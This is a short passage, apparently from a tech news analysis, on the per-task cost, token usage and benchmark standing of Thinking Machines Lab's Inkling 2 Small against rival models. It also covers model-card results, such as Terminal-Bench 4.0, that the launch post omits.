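Inkling 2 Small cost $1.18 per task, up from $0.20 for Inkling-Small, and wrote about 150,000 tokens per task, four times as many. At $1 per million, output tokens account for only about 15 cents of that cost. Most of the rest is input, because an agent that works longer repeatedly rereads files and its own earlier steps. A firm that pays for long tasks can therefore save money by choosing a host with low prices for repeated input. The model was still much cheaper to run than two closed models with similar scores, Gemini 3.8 Flash at $7.77 per task and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $10.02.

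In July, Thinking Machines Lab played down benchmarks, saying that Inkling was not the strongest model available and asking readers to judge it by what they could make of it. In November, the lab led with a benchmark score, but it did not claim to be ahead of everyone, and its tables show where rivals did better. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest score in four of the six coding tests in the launch post and a slightly higher index score, 32.6 to 30.6.

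PyTorchKR noticed that the model card has 17 rows of results that the launch post leaves out. One is Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Inkling 2 Small scored 13.1%, below GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A firm that wants a model to operate a computer through typed commands would learn more from that row than from the index score.
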